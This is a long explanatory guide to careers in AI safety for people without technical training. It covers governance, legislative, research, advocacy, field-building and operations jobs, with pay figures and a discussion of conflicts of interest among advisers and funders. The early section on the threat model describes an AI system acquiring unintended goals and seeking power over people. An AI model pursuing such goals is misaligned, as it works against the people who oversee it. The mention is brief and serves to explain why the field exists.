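# Careers in AI safety without technical training: the jobs, the routes into them and the evidence on their impact

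## AI safety, its employers and the meaning of non-technical work

AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence, especially catastrophic harm. Technical researchers look for ways to train AI models that reliably do what people intend, and to detect models that do not. Other people in AI safety draft laws, run organisations, teach newcomers, report the news and decide which projects to fund. 80,000 Hours uses the term in this broad sense in *AI safety fieldbuilding*, and estimates that over a thousand people were working full time on reducing AI risk by 2025.

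80,000 Hours, a charity that gives free careers advice, focuses its current strategy on a few dangers from AI (80,000 Hours, 2026). An AI system might acquire goals its developers never intended and seek power over people to achieve them, a problem researchers call misalignment. A small group might use AI to seize extreme power, for instance through a coup. AI might also make it much easier to create a dangerous pathogen. At worst, humanity could go extinct or lose the ability to shape its own future. The charity expects AI systems that can do the most economically valuable intellectual tasks to exist by 2040, and potentially much sooner. When it announced its focus on AI, it called the decision a bet and acknowledged that not everyone shares its views on timing or danger.

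Engineering alone cannot make AI safe. Even if researchers solved misalignment completely, a would-be dictator could still use an obedient AI system to take power. A safety technique is also of little use if companies skip it in a race to release their next model. In *Updates to our research about AI risk and careers*, 80,000 Hours argued in 2024 that even a technical breakthrough would probably need rules to ensure that companies apply it consistently, and that society may have to make deliberate decisions about the pace of development to give researchers time. The charity also argues in its strategy that people who get involved now have a chance to influence the laws, norms and institutions for AI, because governments and companies are still forming them.

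AI governance means the laws, standards, institutions and company rules that steer how people build and use AI, and the work of shaping them. The political scientist Allan Dafoe (2022) stresses that it includes much more than what governments do. For example, a company's internal rule about when to release a model is also a form of AI governance.

Direct work is research or policy work on AI safety itself. Field-building, which some funders call capacity-building, is recruiting, training, connecting and funding people so that more and better work gets done. An adviser to a member of Congress does direct work, while the person who runs the fellowship that trained the adviser does field-building. The two can overlap, as when a professor does research and also trains dozens of students. 80,000 Hours notes that SB 1047, a 2024 California AI safety bill, probably introduced many policymakers to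 the subject.

### The employers

Staff at research institutes and think tanks study policy problems, publish reports and brief officials. If a legislature is considering a law that would make AI companies test new models for dangerous abilities before release, the idea may well have started at one of these organisations. Several specialise in AI or have large programmes on it, including the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in Washington, and RAND, a much older and broader American research organisation. Epoch AI, a research nonprofit, supplies data on trends in AI development.

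Campaign groups press for legislation. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund worked on SB 1047, and the Secure AI Project advocates enforceable safety protocols at state and federal level. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit related to the Action Fund, combines advocacy with technical research and field-building, so it doesn't fit a single category.

Inside government, legislators rely on staff to tell them what a bill would do, and ministries and agencies carry out the laws that pass. In the United States, the Department of Commerce matters most for AI at present. In *Technical governance*, 80,000 Hours singles out the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls on AI chips, and its National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes technical standards. Governments have also created institutes that specialise in advanced AI, including the US Center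 for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's AI Security Institute.

The law would apply to frontier AI companies, which train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These companies employ policy, security and governance staff, who can affect what the company releases and how much regulators learn about it. Outside testers such as METR, a nonprofit, check models for dangerous capabilities. Newsrooms inform the public, and some of their AI reporters come through the Tarbell Fellowship, which teaches fellows the fundamentals of AI journalism and pays them a stipend while they work at professional publications.

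Tarbell is one of a group of training organisations, and several others recur in the evidence on these careers:

- BlueDot Impact runs courses on AI safety and governance and helps its students look for work in the field.
- MATS, which began as a part-time project of Stanford students, runs a fellowship that is mainly for researchers.
- The Horizon Institute for Public Service offers fellowships to people who want to enter policy. GovAI and IAPS run fellowships beside their research.
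- Kairos supports student organisers of university AI safety groups, and Constellation runs a workspace and fellowships.

Most nonprofits in the field depend on grants. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is by far the largest funder. According to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, it gave over $400 million to AI safety in 2025 and plans to spend over $1 billion in 2026; all donors together gave about $9 million in 2017. Longview Philanthropy is a smaller grantmaker. Funders employ few people, but their staff help decide which other employers can hire.

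### Degrees of technical knowledge

"Non-technical" is a matter of degree, and you can tell very little about how technical a job is from the employer's name. A laboratory that employs machine-learning researchers (people who build programs that learn from data) also needs someone to manage its money and its office.

Some jobs, such as organising events, need no knowledge of machine learning. An event organiser chooses a venue, deals with suppliers and gets the right people into the room. Avital, who wrote 80,000 Hours' *AI safety needs more than engineers*, once assumed that the field had no place for a writer and researcher who liked talking to people, and went to graduate school for medieval history instead. Avital later realised that technical organisations also hire staff, hold events, raise money and explain their ideas to outsiders. Even for these jobs, 80,000 Hours advises applicants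 to learn what is happening in AI and what the risks are. Employers often call this knowledge "context", meaning familiarity with the field's arguments, organisations and priorities, which applicants can gain through reading and conversation, without mathematics.

Other jobs require understanding the technology well enough to explain it. A Senate staffer, for example, may work for a senator who has to vote on a bill with a compute threshold, a rule that applies only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. The staffer will never train a model, but has to be able to explain in a few sentences what the threshold measures and which companies it would cover. 80,000 Hours, in *AI policy in the US government*, rates political and relationship-building skills as highly as subject expertise for such posts, and warns that long hours and high turnover are common.

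Technical governance normally calls for a quantitative background, most often in computer science or machine learning. Chip export controls show why. When the United States first restricted exports of advanced AI chips in October 2022, the rules set a performance threshold. Within months, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers a chip with the same underlying design and one specification changed just enough to fall below it. The rule lacked a definition that matched its purpose, and writing one takes someone who understands how chips work. Political will was hardly the obstacle, since in January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to close a different loophole, which let companies use controlled chips remotely through the cloud.

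Technical governance jobs require less technical expertise than their name suggests. 80,000 Hours reports that people with a bachelor's degree in computer science or a master's in machine learning often find that their knowledge is highly valued in Washington, and that explaining a technical idea clearly often matters more than being at the research frontier. Some of the jobs involve more writing and talking than building. The charity also says that people with substantial skills in another relevant area can do certain technical governance jobs with much less technical depth. A lawyer or former official without a quantitative degree could therefore do some of this work, but probably couldn't design a chip threshold.

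### The other profession called AI governance

A search for "AI governance" on a general job site is likely to turn up compliance jobs rather than AI safety jobs. Banks, retailers, hospitals and software firms that use AI need staff to make sure they comply with privacy law, the European Union's AI Act and their own policies. There appear to be far more of these jobs than AI governance jobs focused on safety.

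The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), a trade body, has done much to organise this occupation. In March 2024 it launched an examination for a certificate in AI governance (IAPP, 2024). When it introduced the training course, its president, Trevor Hughes, said the world needed tens of thousands of AI governance professionals. In spring 2024 the association surveyed more than 670 people in 45 countries and territories. In *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*, Sentinella, Fuelle and colleagues (2025) report that 77% of respondents' organisations were working on AI governance, including 30% of those that did not yet use AI. Responsibility lay most often with the privacy team (22%), the legal and compliance team (22%) or the IT department (17%). People who answer a privacy association's governance survey probably work for organisations that already take the subject seriously,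 so 77% is likely to be too high for companies in general. The departments responsible are more informative, because they show that the occupation has grown out of data protection and corporate law.

The two kinds of governance address different questions. A compliance officer might ask whether the company's recruitment software treats applicants unfairly or exposes their personal data. Somebody in catastrophic-risk governance might ask whether a developer's next model could help an amateur make a biological weapon and, if so, what the state should require of the developer. The distinction is nearly as old as the field. In *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*, Miles Brundage separated short-term issues, such as driverless-car liability and biased algorithms, from long-term ones that arise mainly with much more advanced AI, though he did not think the line was very solid. He estimated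 that less than 10% of AI policy work concerned highly capable future systems. The Institute for Law & AI adds the word "advanced" for clarity, and its literature review, *Advanced AI Governance*, describes an "advanced AI governance" community with its own research programmes.

Brundage thought that work on near-term policy could prepare people for work on long-term policy, partly because some of the same policy tools may apply to both. Salary figures, however, are harder to apply across different kinds of work. *Salary and Jobs Report 2025-26* (Kanthasamy and Jones, 2025) found median pay of $151,800 among respondents who worked only on AI governance. These were corporate specialists who answered the IAPP's survey, so the figure is not a reliable guide to pay at a think tank or campaign group.

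### How careers advice changed, and who gives it

In the 2010s the advice to most people without research talent was, roughly, to prepare and wait. Brundage, then at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wrote a guide for 80,000 Hours in 2017 with a nearly complete list of places doing serious long-term policy research. It had eight entries. He favoured research over advocacy because there were so few good proposals to advocate. Carrick Flynn, who recruited for the same institute, wrote in *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* (2017) that putting policy into practice was "mostly stalled" until researchers had worked out what to ask for. He told most interested people to build up skills and influence in the meantime, but made an exception for experienced managers and administrators, whom the institute needed at once. 80,000 Hours later published *The case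 for building expertise to work on US AI policy*, which urged a significant number of people to prepare for American policy work. Interest in regulating AI grew quickly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. In August 2024 80,000 Hours moved AI governance and policy to the top of its list of careers, above technical safety research, citing among other things a large increase in vacancies, governments that were readier to act, and industry resistance to regulation. The charity has since changed the list's format again, and by June 2026 its *Top career paths* marked six paths as a "key bottleneck", among them field-building, grantmaking, US electoral politics and technical governance. Technical safety research was on the list without that label.

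The 2024 change rested on conversations with experts and the staff's reading of events. Nobody had measured and compared the impact of the two careers. This matters because 80,000 Hours promotes the careers it studies, by advising individuals, finding candidates for employers and running a job board. Its guide to field-building recommends the kind of work the charity does and names the charity as an example. It also considers itself part of effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money, and many AI safety funders and organisations have roots in that movement.

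The charity also has financial ties to the main funder. By January 2026 it had received about £45 million in donations, and 80,000 Hours' *Our donors* lists over £20 million of that from Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving's own money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The charity's guide to grantmaking discloses at the top that its author used to work for Coefficient Giving and interviewed its staff for the guide. Coefficient Giving also has ties to what it studies. It has surveyed several hundred people in the field about what led them there, and it funds the kind of field-building projects that many of them credited.

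The two organisations know the field well and collect data that hardly anyone else has, and their findings may still be correct. But both would find it awkward to discover that these careers achieve little, so a favourable estimate from either is weaker evidence than the same estimate from someone with nothing at stake.

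## Governance jobs in government, research institutes, companies and campaigns

People in AI governance jobs mostly write documents, such as reports, memos, bills, technical guidelines and legal complaints, which other people can accept, change or ignore. Mandatory incident reporting is a useful example because it is already law in some places. These laws require AI companies to tell the authorities when one of their models causes serious harm or comes close to it.

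### One proposal, from paper to penalty

A policy researcher usually starts the process. The general idea is not new, since airlines have reported near-misses for decades, but someone has to work out what counts as an incident, how soon the company must report it and to which office, and whether the public can read the report. If the definition of an incident is too narrow, companies will find reasons not to report, and if it is too broad, the regulator will get more trivial reports than it can handle. In California, the governor had asked a group of experts for advice on advanced AI, and their June 2025 report recommended such a system.

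Few legislators will read a forty-page paper, so a legislative assistant cuts it down to a memo of a page or two that explains what the proposal would do, which companies it would cover, who will object and which colleagues might support it. Lobbyists on both sides bring the assistant their own versions, sometimes with suggested wording. If the legislator decides to go ahead, lawyers write the bill. In the US Senate, a nonpartisan office with 45 attorneys drafts and edits nearly all the legislation the Senate considers, according to the Senate Office of the Legislative Counsel's *Legislative Assistant Job in Washington, DC* (2025). Committee staff then find witnesses for a hearing and prepare the markup, the meeting where members debate and amend the text.

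California's SB 53 went through a similar process in the state legislature before the governor signed it in 2025. The law requires large AI developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If people face imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York and Illinois now have similar laws, which Zweifel-Keegan calls copycats of California's in *A view from DC*.

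Even a detailed statute leaves a lot for civil servants to settle. If a law requires companies to report incidents, civil servants have to design the form, decide who handles the reports and tell companies what to do in doubtful cases. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The accompanying code of practice, written by experts, sets deadlines of two to fifteen days, depending on the harm.

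Someone on the company's policy, legal or safety staff has to decide whether an event meets the definition of a reportable incident, and file the report if it does. If the company conceals an incident, California's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. The state's lawyers would then argue over a definition that a researcher first proposed and half a dozen other people have since rewritten.

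In 2017 Carrick Flynn thought policy work had stalled for lack of research. 80,000 Hours now argues that the later steps are often the bigger bottleneck: getting the details right, handling rivalry between agencies and drafting language that holds up.

### Legislative staff

Staff in an American lawmaker's personal office usually cover AI alongside many other subjects. Senator Edward J. Markey's advertisement for a *Legislative Assistant* (2025) described a portfolio of technology, telecoms, space and science. In a typical month the assistant might brief the senator before a committee vote, draft an amendment, look for a Republican to co-sponsor it and meet constituents with complaints about their phone company. Markey's office also wanted the assistant to get amendments and bills passed, which means persuading other offices as well as writing.

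Committee staff specialise more than personal-office staff and do more of the drafting. In February 2025, a House subcommittee advertised for a lawyer to research the law, draft and review bills, write briefing papers, prepare hearings and markups, advise the chairman, and represent the subcommittee in meetings with agencies and interest groups (HVAPS, 2025). 80,000 Hours considers committee posts more influential on AI than personal-office posts, and harder to get. A common route is to start in the office of a member who is active on AI and move to a committee later.

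The choice of committee matters, and their names can be misleading. The House Judiciary Committee has a subcommittee with "Artificial Intelligence" in its title, but 80,000 Hours reports that its AI work is mostly about copyright and patents. The House science committee oversees the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), so it is much more relevant to model testing. The appropriations committees decide how much money agencies get for this work, and 80,000 Hours thinks people underrate them.

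Congressional offices look for people who know enough about AI to take part in the debate, understand how bills move through Congress and get on well with others. Policy master's degrees, law degrees, doctorates and experience in a campaign or state legislature all help. Some people enter through fellowships such as TechCongress, which places equal numbers of fellows in Democratic and Republican offices, where they write letters and memos, do research and staff hearings.

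A staffer can only do what the legislator is willing to back. Minority-party staff are further limited because the majority controls which bills come to a vote. The Senate's drafting attorneys stay out of party politics by serving all senators, but they have to draft bills they may think foolish. They can influence a bill's wording but have very little influence over its purpose.

### Civil servants and political appointees

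American agencies employ both political appointees and civil servants as policy officials. The White House chooses the appointees, who set an agency's direction, nearly always belong to the president's party and leave when the administration does. Civil servants carry out the policies and stay on between administrations. 80,000 Hours considers appointees' jobs more influential. It generally advises against starting in a junior civil service post, because promotion to a senior one takes so long, but makes an exception for people who already have a strong record outside government. The White House's own science, budget and national security offices also shape AI policy, and their posts are among the hardest to get.

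The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, assesses threats from advanced AI systems. In February 2026 it was hiring a social scientist to manage its dealings with frontier AI companies. NIST's *Industry Partnerships Manager* (2026) lists the duties as negotiating agreements with the companies, running working groups of outside experts, and taking technical documents through public comment and revision. Much of the job is persuasion, because the companies decide whether to sign the agreements.

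Applicants for the CAISI post needed a degree in a social or behavioural science, or equivalent experience. They also needed at least a year of senior work that included managing major programmes, negotiating formal partnerships and settling disputes among experts. NIST recruited under a special authority for occupations with a severe shortage of candidates. The vacancy is good evidence that someone without an engineering degree can hold a central job in government AI policy. However, the job was not entry-level, and NIST expected the manager to act as a "technical authority" when experts disagreed.

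CAISI's legal position is weak. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* says that no statute authorises the centre and that it lacks proper funding. The institute is an advocacy group arguing for more government capacity, so it has reason to stress the gaps. But a new administration can fairly easily reshape an office that Congress has never established in law. The centre's leadership is also insecure. One director was out after three months, according to CyberScoop's *CAISI*, a news page about the centre.

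Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, is also part of a government department. The government created it as a research body, not a regulator. Its staff send their findings to ministers and the companies concerned, who decide what to do. Some of its research is social science. In 2026 it was recruiting a research assistant in London to study how AI systems change what people believe and do.

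Officials at the EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, write guidance on the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, examine the documents that companies submit and prepare enforcement decisions. The Act allows the Commission to demand information, evaluate a model and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The work suits lawyers and policy officers as well as engineers. Commission posts normally require citizenship of an EU country, and many are fixed-term contracts.

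State governments offer similar work on a smaller scale. The California Council on Science and Technology sought a mid-career AI expert to work at the state's technology department from May 2026 to June 2027. The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *AI Policy Fellow, California Department of Technology* lists the duties as summarising what outside groups want, contributing to reports for the legislature, and advising on the safety and transparency of advanced AI. The post is more consequential because SB 53 directs the department to recommend regular updates to the law's definitions of which models and developers it covers.

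80,000 Hours points out that state governments move faster than the federal government and that their jobs are less competitive. The best prospects are in the largest states and in Washington state. The main danger is pre-emption, in which Congress passes a law that overrides state laws and undoes years of work.

### Policy researchers

Researchers at institutes such as GovAI, IAPS and RAND write for officials and companies. A research fellow at GovAI leads and publishes original studies, advises decision-makers, brings interested parties together and supervises junior researchers, according to the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Research Fellow* listing of July 2026. Much of this output never becomes public. GovAI's *Entrepreneur-in-Residence* (2026) describes the institute's work as a mixture of publications and "bespoke analysis". For example, a fellow might spend three weeks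 of a month on a paper and the fourth on a private memo for an official.

RAND works more often under contract, so the agency paying for the research is likely to at least read it. 80,000 Hours says people commonly move between government and contractors like RAND over a career, and some join these contractors when their party is out of power.

This work doesn't require a particular degree. GovAI lists expertise on its team that ranges from risk management and economics to US–China relations and forecasting. A good publication may count for more than a long CV. According to 80,000 Hours, one substantial and widely read analysis can establish its author as a credible voice in technical governance. Researchers also have to keep up with a debate that moves quickly. Zweifel-Keegan explains that the first laws on frontier AI treated each model as a finished product that regulators could review,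 whereas the newest proposals of late 2026 try to control the speed of development.

One risk of AI governance research is that nobody uses it. In 2023 several experts warned 80,000 Hours that much of it might prove useless, and the charity advised researchers to get early feedback from people with experience in policy and the technology.

GovAI now also pays people to start organisations. It offers a year's salary and about $150,000 in seed money because it thinks the field has too few organisations to do all the important work. It suggests, for example, an organisation that places AI experts in governments outside the United States. GovAI says it expects some participants to conclude that their idea isn't worth pursuing.

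### Lawyers and standards writers

Lawyers work at almost every stage of regulation, from research to enforcement. Legal researchers at a university or institute can examine whether a state has the power to impose a rule. Agency lawyers try to write regulations that a court will uphold, and company lawyers look for the narrowest reading that a court might accept. A small flaw in the wording can defeat a rule, as happened with the first American limits on chip exports.

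Standards writers deal with questions too detailed for a statute. A law might require "adequate testing" of a model without specifying how to run the tests, how many attempts to make or what counts as a failure. Standards writers settle these details in a technical standard that companies and regulators can all use.

CAISI advertised a standards job at the same time as its partnerships post. The job, listed in NIST's *AI Standards Architect* (2026), involves researching and writing guidelines on how to test AI systems, secure them and make them work together. Nonprofits also hire for standards work. For example, SaferAI was recruiting a standards researcher in Paris, London or remotely in 2026. In a month, someone in this kind of job might revise one chapter and reply to a hundred comments from companies, academics and rival standards bodies.

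Companies can adopt a standard voluntarily, and legislators can refer to it in a law. GovAI calls the lack of standards for frontier AI "a significant blocker to progress". It wants a new organisation to produce "proto-standards", provisional recommendations that experts agree on quickly and revise as the technology changes. One might specify how hard it should be to get round the safeguards on a frontier model. GovAI proposes this partly because formal standards work depends on consensus and often takes years. The companies that take part in that work also have commercial reasons to prefer a lenient standard.

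### Policy staff at frontier AI companies

Policy teams at frontier AI companies do two kinds of work. Some staff work on the company's own conduct by considering how a new model might cause harm, proposing rules for its release and pressing for outside testing. Others explain the company's position on bills to governments or make sure the company obeys laws already in force. 80,000 Hours described both kinds of work in 2023, when few of those laws existed. SB 53 has since given the teams regular duties, because it requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report on new models and incidents.

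In the month before a model's release, a policy manager might update the safety framework, agree the terms of a test with CAISI and draft comments on a proposed regulation. Executives make the final decision on the release. People who have worked in government or law are useful in this job because they know what officials will ask. Outside testers such as METR need similar people to manage relations with companies and regulators.

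80,000 Hours expected conflict over safety policies at AI companies because these companies have strong commercial reasons to build more powerful systems, which can carry more risk. An employee may win an argument about information security but lose one about a release date, and may have to defend the company's opposition to a law the employee privately supports. People in the field disagree about whether to take these jobs at all.

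### Lobbyists, campaigners and candidates

Lobbyists and campaigners bring proposals to people who might otherwise never hear of them. They meet legislators' staff, write one-page summaries, gather signatures from allied groups and find witnesses for hearings. 80,000 Hours knew of few openings in advocacy in 2023, but by 2025 Washington had established employers, including Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI).

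ARI listed seven preferred qualifications for one advocacy post, and only one was knowledge of AI policy and new technologies. Nearly all the others concerned people: experience on Capitol Hill, a strong network in Washington, coalition-building, a reputation for integrity and the ability to work with both parties. For this kind of work, a former congressional aide who has read about AI for three months may be a better candidate than an AI specialist who has never met a legislator.

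Advocacy can backfire. 80,000 Hours warned that a campaign can polarise opinion, and that a misleading message can discredit the campaigners and their allies. US law limits how much charities can lobby, which is one reason groups set up separate action funds. Campaigners also compete with AI companies' lobbyists, who often understand the technology better and have a financial stake in the result.

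Running for office is the riskiest option, because a candidate who loses gets none of the powers of the job. A member of Congress can introduce a bill, question a company's chief executive in public and hire staff who understand AI, but spends most of the week on other subjects. People who don't want to run can work on a campaign, which 80,000 Hours describes as a possible route to a congressional staff job if the candidate wins.

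### Pay

Congressional pay is public. The House staff figures below are 2025 medians in 2026 dollars, from the Congressional Research Service's *Staff Pay, Selected Positions in House Member Offices, 2001-2025* (2026) and its companion report on House committees. The other figures are pay ranges advertised in 2025 and 2026. The range for a junior post at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, comes from its advertisement, *Research Assistant, Technology Policy*.

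| Job | Employer | Annual pay |
|---|---|---|
| Research assistant, technology policy | American Enterprise Institute | $50,000–$54,000 |
| Legislative assistant | House member's office | $80,110 |
| Legislative director | House member's office | $122,657 |
| Professional staff member | House committee | $129,509 |
| Counsel | House committee | $149,718 |
| AI standards architect | CAISI | $85,447–$187,093 |
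| Industry partnerships manager | CAISI | $169,279–$197,200 |
| AI policy fellow | California Department of Technology | $90,000–$110,000 |
| Research fellow | GovAI | £84,000–£103,500 or $134,500–$170,000 |
| Advocacy post | Americans for Responsible Innovation | $80,000–$110,000 |

The congressional medians probably overstate what a newcomer earns. The Congressional Research Service counted only people who had held the same job title for a whole calendar year, so it left out anyone who started or quit during the year. It also had no data for newly elected members' first year. The committee samples are small, and the median for counsel is based on 14 people. Professional staff members whose titles showed they worked for the minority party had a median of $103,657, about $26,000 below the median for other professional staff members.

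Members of Congress earn $174,000 a year, less than the median chief of staff in a House office. Their pay has lost about a third of its value since 2001.

People with technical skills give up the most money by choosing policy. 80,000 Hours notes that frontier AI companies pay technical staff much more than governments or think tanks do, and that the gap widens with seniority. Someone with a history degree gives up less, and GovAI's salary range is high compared with most charities.

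### Corporate compliance

Demand for AI compliance staff in ordinary companies is strong. Casovan's *AI Governance Skills Framework*, based on public job profiles collected from January to July 2026, sorts the work into eight types: policy, governance, technical, product, ethics, risk, legal and assurance. Sentinella and colleagues report that only 10 of 671 respondents to a 2024 survey by the privacy association IAPP expected to need no additional AI governance staff within a year. In the association's 2025 pay survey, which had more than 1,600 responses, Kanthasamy and Jones found median pay of $169,700 for people who combined privacy with AI governance, about $18,000 more than for AI governance alone. The median for legal and compliance staff in the technology sector was $205,000. At least 77% of respondents held one of the association's certificates, so the results represent certificate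 holders better than the occupation as a whole. These jobs do little directly to reduce catastrophic risk. A compliance officer at a hospital can stop it from buying a biased diagnostic tool, but cannot influence how a frontier company trains its next model. The experience may still be useful later, because someone who has run audits and incident procedures at a bank could do similar work for a frontier company, an auditor or a regulator.

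### Citizenship, party, hours and doubt

Most US federal jobs require citizenship. Some congressional offices can hire permanent residents, though 80,000 Hours says not being a citizen makes an already difficult job search harder. Many think tanks are open to foreigners. Intelligence and defence posts often also require a security clearance, which can take many months. Illegal drug use generally disqualifies an applicant, including marijuana use in states that have legalised it.

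Work in Congress is nearly always partisan, and a donation to one party's candidate may be enough to rule somebody out of many jobs with the other. An appointee can lose a job overnight because of an election that had nothing to do with AI. The long hours make burnout common, and staff often have to rebuild relationships with new colleagues and bosses. 80,000 Hours also warns people who dislike networking and status-seeking to think hard before moving to Washington.

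Government officials can also do harm, for example by tying AI safety to one political camp, reassuring the public about a danger that remains, or blocking a technology that would have helped people. A bad law may survive for years because reversing it takes another majority, whereas a think tank can withdraw a bad report fairly easily.

Even people who get their law passed may never learn whether it helped. 80,000 Hours gives the example of the American opioid crisis. Congress passed major laws in 2016 and 2018 that dealt mainly with prescriptions, while illegally made fentanyl was driving the increase in deaths, which continued until 2022. Officials could count those deaths, but the effect of AI incident reporting would be harder to judge. A year without a serious report could mean that companies had become more careful, that they were hiding incidents, or that nothing dangerous would have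 happened anyway.

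## Field-building, management and communication jobs

The organisations that shape AI policy also need people to run them, recruit staff and raise money. Other people create the courses, student groups and podcasts that first led many of those staff to take AI safety seriously.

### Running an organisation

A chief operating officer (COO) turns the leaders' decisions into budgets, hiring plans and procedures. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) advertised for one in April 2026. The COO would draw up the budget, forecast how long the money will last, report to the board, manage the operations team, set who makes which decisions, and resolve disputes between teams over staff and money. 80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well* compares the job to strategy consulting, except that the COO stays to carry out the plan. In a small organisation the COO may also run a hiring round or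 an event, but other people almost always handle payroll and taxes.

A chief of staff works for one executive and takes over as much of that person's work as possible. The Center for AI Safety's *Chief of Staff* (2026) advertisement lists duties that include running the weekly executive meeting, controlling the president's calendar, following up on unfinished work, mediating disagreements and representing the president in contract talks. The centre also expects the chief of staff to build systems that let it run without its president for two weeks or more.

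Recruiters write job descriptions, advertise, screen applications, design interview questions and work tests, and keep candidates informed. In its *Recruiting Lead* advertisement of August 2026, the fellowship provider MATS wanted its first dedicated recruiter to double its staff by filling more than 40 posts in a year. At the Centre for the Governance of AI, the recruiter often evaluates candidates as well, according to its *Hiring Specialist* advertisement.

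### Running programmes, courses and events

Programme managers run a fellowship or similar scheme from the first application to the last day. In 2026, MATS was looking for two to run its fellowship extension, in which 70 to 80 researchers continue their projects for another six to twelve months. Its *Extension Program Manager* advertisement describes a week in which the manager corrects a stipend, outlines a workshop and automates a database. The manager also welcomes new fellows, organises the reviewers who decide which fellows can stay on, and tracks the jobs fellows get afterwards.

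Research managers look after research projects. At MATS, they meet fellows and their mentors, comment on draft papers, run research meetings, work out how to finish stalled projects, and give career advice. MATS's *Research Manager* advertisement accepts a degree in the social sciences, or equivalent experience, and two to five years in some mix of management, mentoring, research and policy. After speaking to Ryan Kidd, MATS's co-executive director, 80,000 Hours wrote in *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* that research managers often don't need to be great researchers. Project managers and executive coaches can do the job well.

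Course designers spend much of their time on work other than preparing teaching materials. In 2025 BlueDot Impact told applicants for a course specialist post that they would spend 30% of their time designing and running training, 30% helping graduates find work, 20% recruiting participants and 20% deciding what the field needed. A designer on the governance course might choose the readings on chip export controls, brief the discussion leaders, rewrite a session that confused people and introduce a promising student to an employer.

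University group organisers do much of this work unpaid or for a small stipend. They recruit at the start of term, run weekly reading groups, invite speakers, talk to keen members about careers, and find a successor before they graduate. Harvard's AI Safety Student Team is a well-known example. 80,000 Hours warns that such groups easily fall apart without strong organisers. Pathfinder, a fellowship that gives organisers money and a mentor, grew from 15 organisers per semester to more than 100, according to Kairos (2026), which also announced $50 million in new funding.

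Event organisers book venues and suppliers, send invitations, arrange travel and solve problems on the day. The research organisation FAR.AI advertised for a *Senior Project Manager (Events)* to run everything from international conferences to small workshops. It has a separate job, *Senior Programs and Strategy Manager*, for choosing the subject, agenda and speakers. The Safe AI Forum, which organises international dialogues on AI, offered a more junior events post in 2026 that involved four to eight trips a year.

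### Giving out grants

A grantmaker looks for projects, questions the people who run them, checks their budgets and track records, and writes a recommendation for whoever controls the money. Grantmakers may also suggest a project that nobody has proposed and look for someone to lead it. Coefficient Giving provided the $50 million for Kairos, which covers two years. Kairos thanked the funder's staff for pushing it to be ambitious and for "substantially shaping" its strategy, so a grantmaker can influence an organisation a good deal without working there.

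Some grantmaking jobs are technical. The OpenAI Foundation advertised for a *Program Officer, AI Model Safety* with at least three years in AI safety and deep knowledge of how researchers test models. The foundation is OpenAI's nonprofit parent, so the models this officer pays outsiders to test may include OpenAI's own. A former teacher or manager would have a better chance of a job with a funder of courses and student groups.

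### Journalism, video and podcasts

A reporter on AI might spend a week reading a company's safety report for a new model, phoning former employees, asking an independent researcher whether the tests support the report's conclusions, and asking the company for comment. The Tarbell Fellowship trains people for this work. Journalism fits awkwardly with field-building, because a good reporter has to be willing to publish stories that embarrass AI safety organisations.

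Video and podcast makers have more freedom to argue a case. Podcast producers choose guests, read their work, prepare questions, edit the recording and cut short clips to attract new listeners. Video makers also write scripts, film, commission graphics and check every claim with someone who knows the subject. Examples include the 80,000 Hours Podcast and the same charity's video channel, AI in Context. 80,000 Hours says people often first hear about AI safety through projects like these.

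### Why employers ask for context

Although none of these jobs involves training a model, many employers want applicants who already have context on AI safety. 80,000 Hours gives three reasons: senior staff have to make decisions that depend on the organisation's view of AI, people enjoy the work more if they believe in it, and newcomers take a long time to train. The first is probably the most important. For example, a decision may depend on the organisation's AI timelines, meaning its estimates of when AI will become powerful enough to transform the world.

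Suppose a small charity can afford one of two programmes. A university programme would bring 20 students into AI safety jobs after four years, when they graduate. A course for mid-career lawyers and officials would bring in 6 people after six months. The charity wants as many years of work as possible before AI becomes so powerful that human work on safety no longer makes much difference. If that happens in *T* years, the students contribute 20 × (*T* − 4) years of work, or none if *T* is below 4, and the professionals contribute 6 × (*T* − 0.5).

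| Time until transformative AI | Students | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 0 years of work | 15 years of work |
| 5.5 years | 30 years of work | 30 years of work |
| 10 years | 120 years of work | 57 years of work |

Nobody knows *T*, so the manager has to use probabilities. If *T* can only be three or ten years, the student programme has the higher expected total unless the manager is more than about 81% sure of three years. A manager who is 60% sure of three years, for example, should still choose the student programme. An experienced finance director could easily do this arithmetic but would need someone else to supply the probabilities and the four-year delay.

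Kairos faced a similar choice. It once estimated that its most promising participants would take one to three years to start doing useful work, and considered a major change of direction in case AI developed too fast for them to contribute in time. It now estimates five to nine months and is expanding its support for university groups. The new figure applies only to the best participants, roughly the top 30% in Pathfinder. In the example above, if 6 of the 20 students started after six months, the student programme would produce 15 years of work even if *T* were three years, as much as the course for professionals. Kairos bases the estimate on its own observations and attributes the change mainly to a greater sense of urgency.

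One employer told 80,000 Hours that it would give up several years of management experience for a candidate who could stand in for its leaders on questions like "designing a budget given short AI timelines". But 80,000 Hours says employers usually demand less context for well-defined jobs, such as setting up a personnel or IT system. Topaz, agucova and Bates, in *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers. It's Generalists*, similarly distinguish "hard ops", such as finance and law, where an experienced outsider is usually good enough, from "soft ops", such as managing programmes, where they think context matters more than professional expertise.

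### The outsiders' objection

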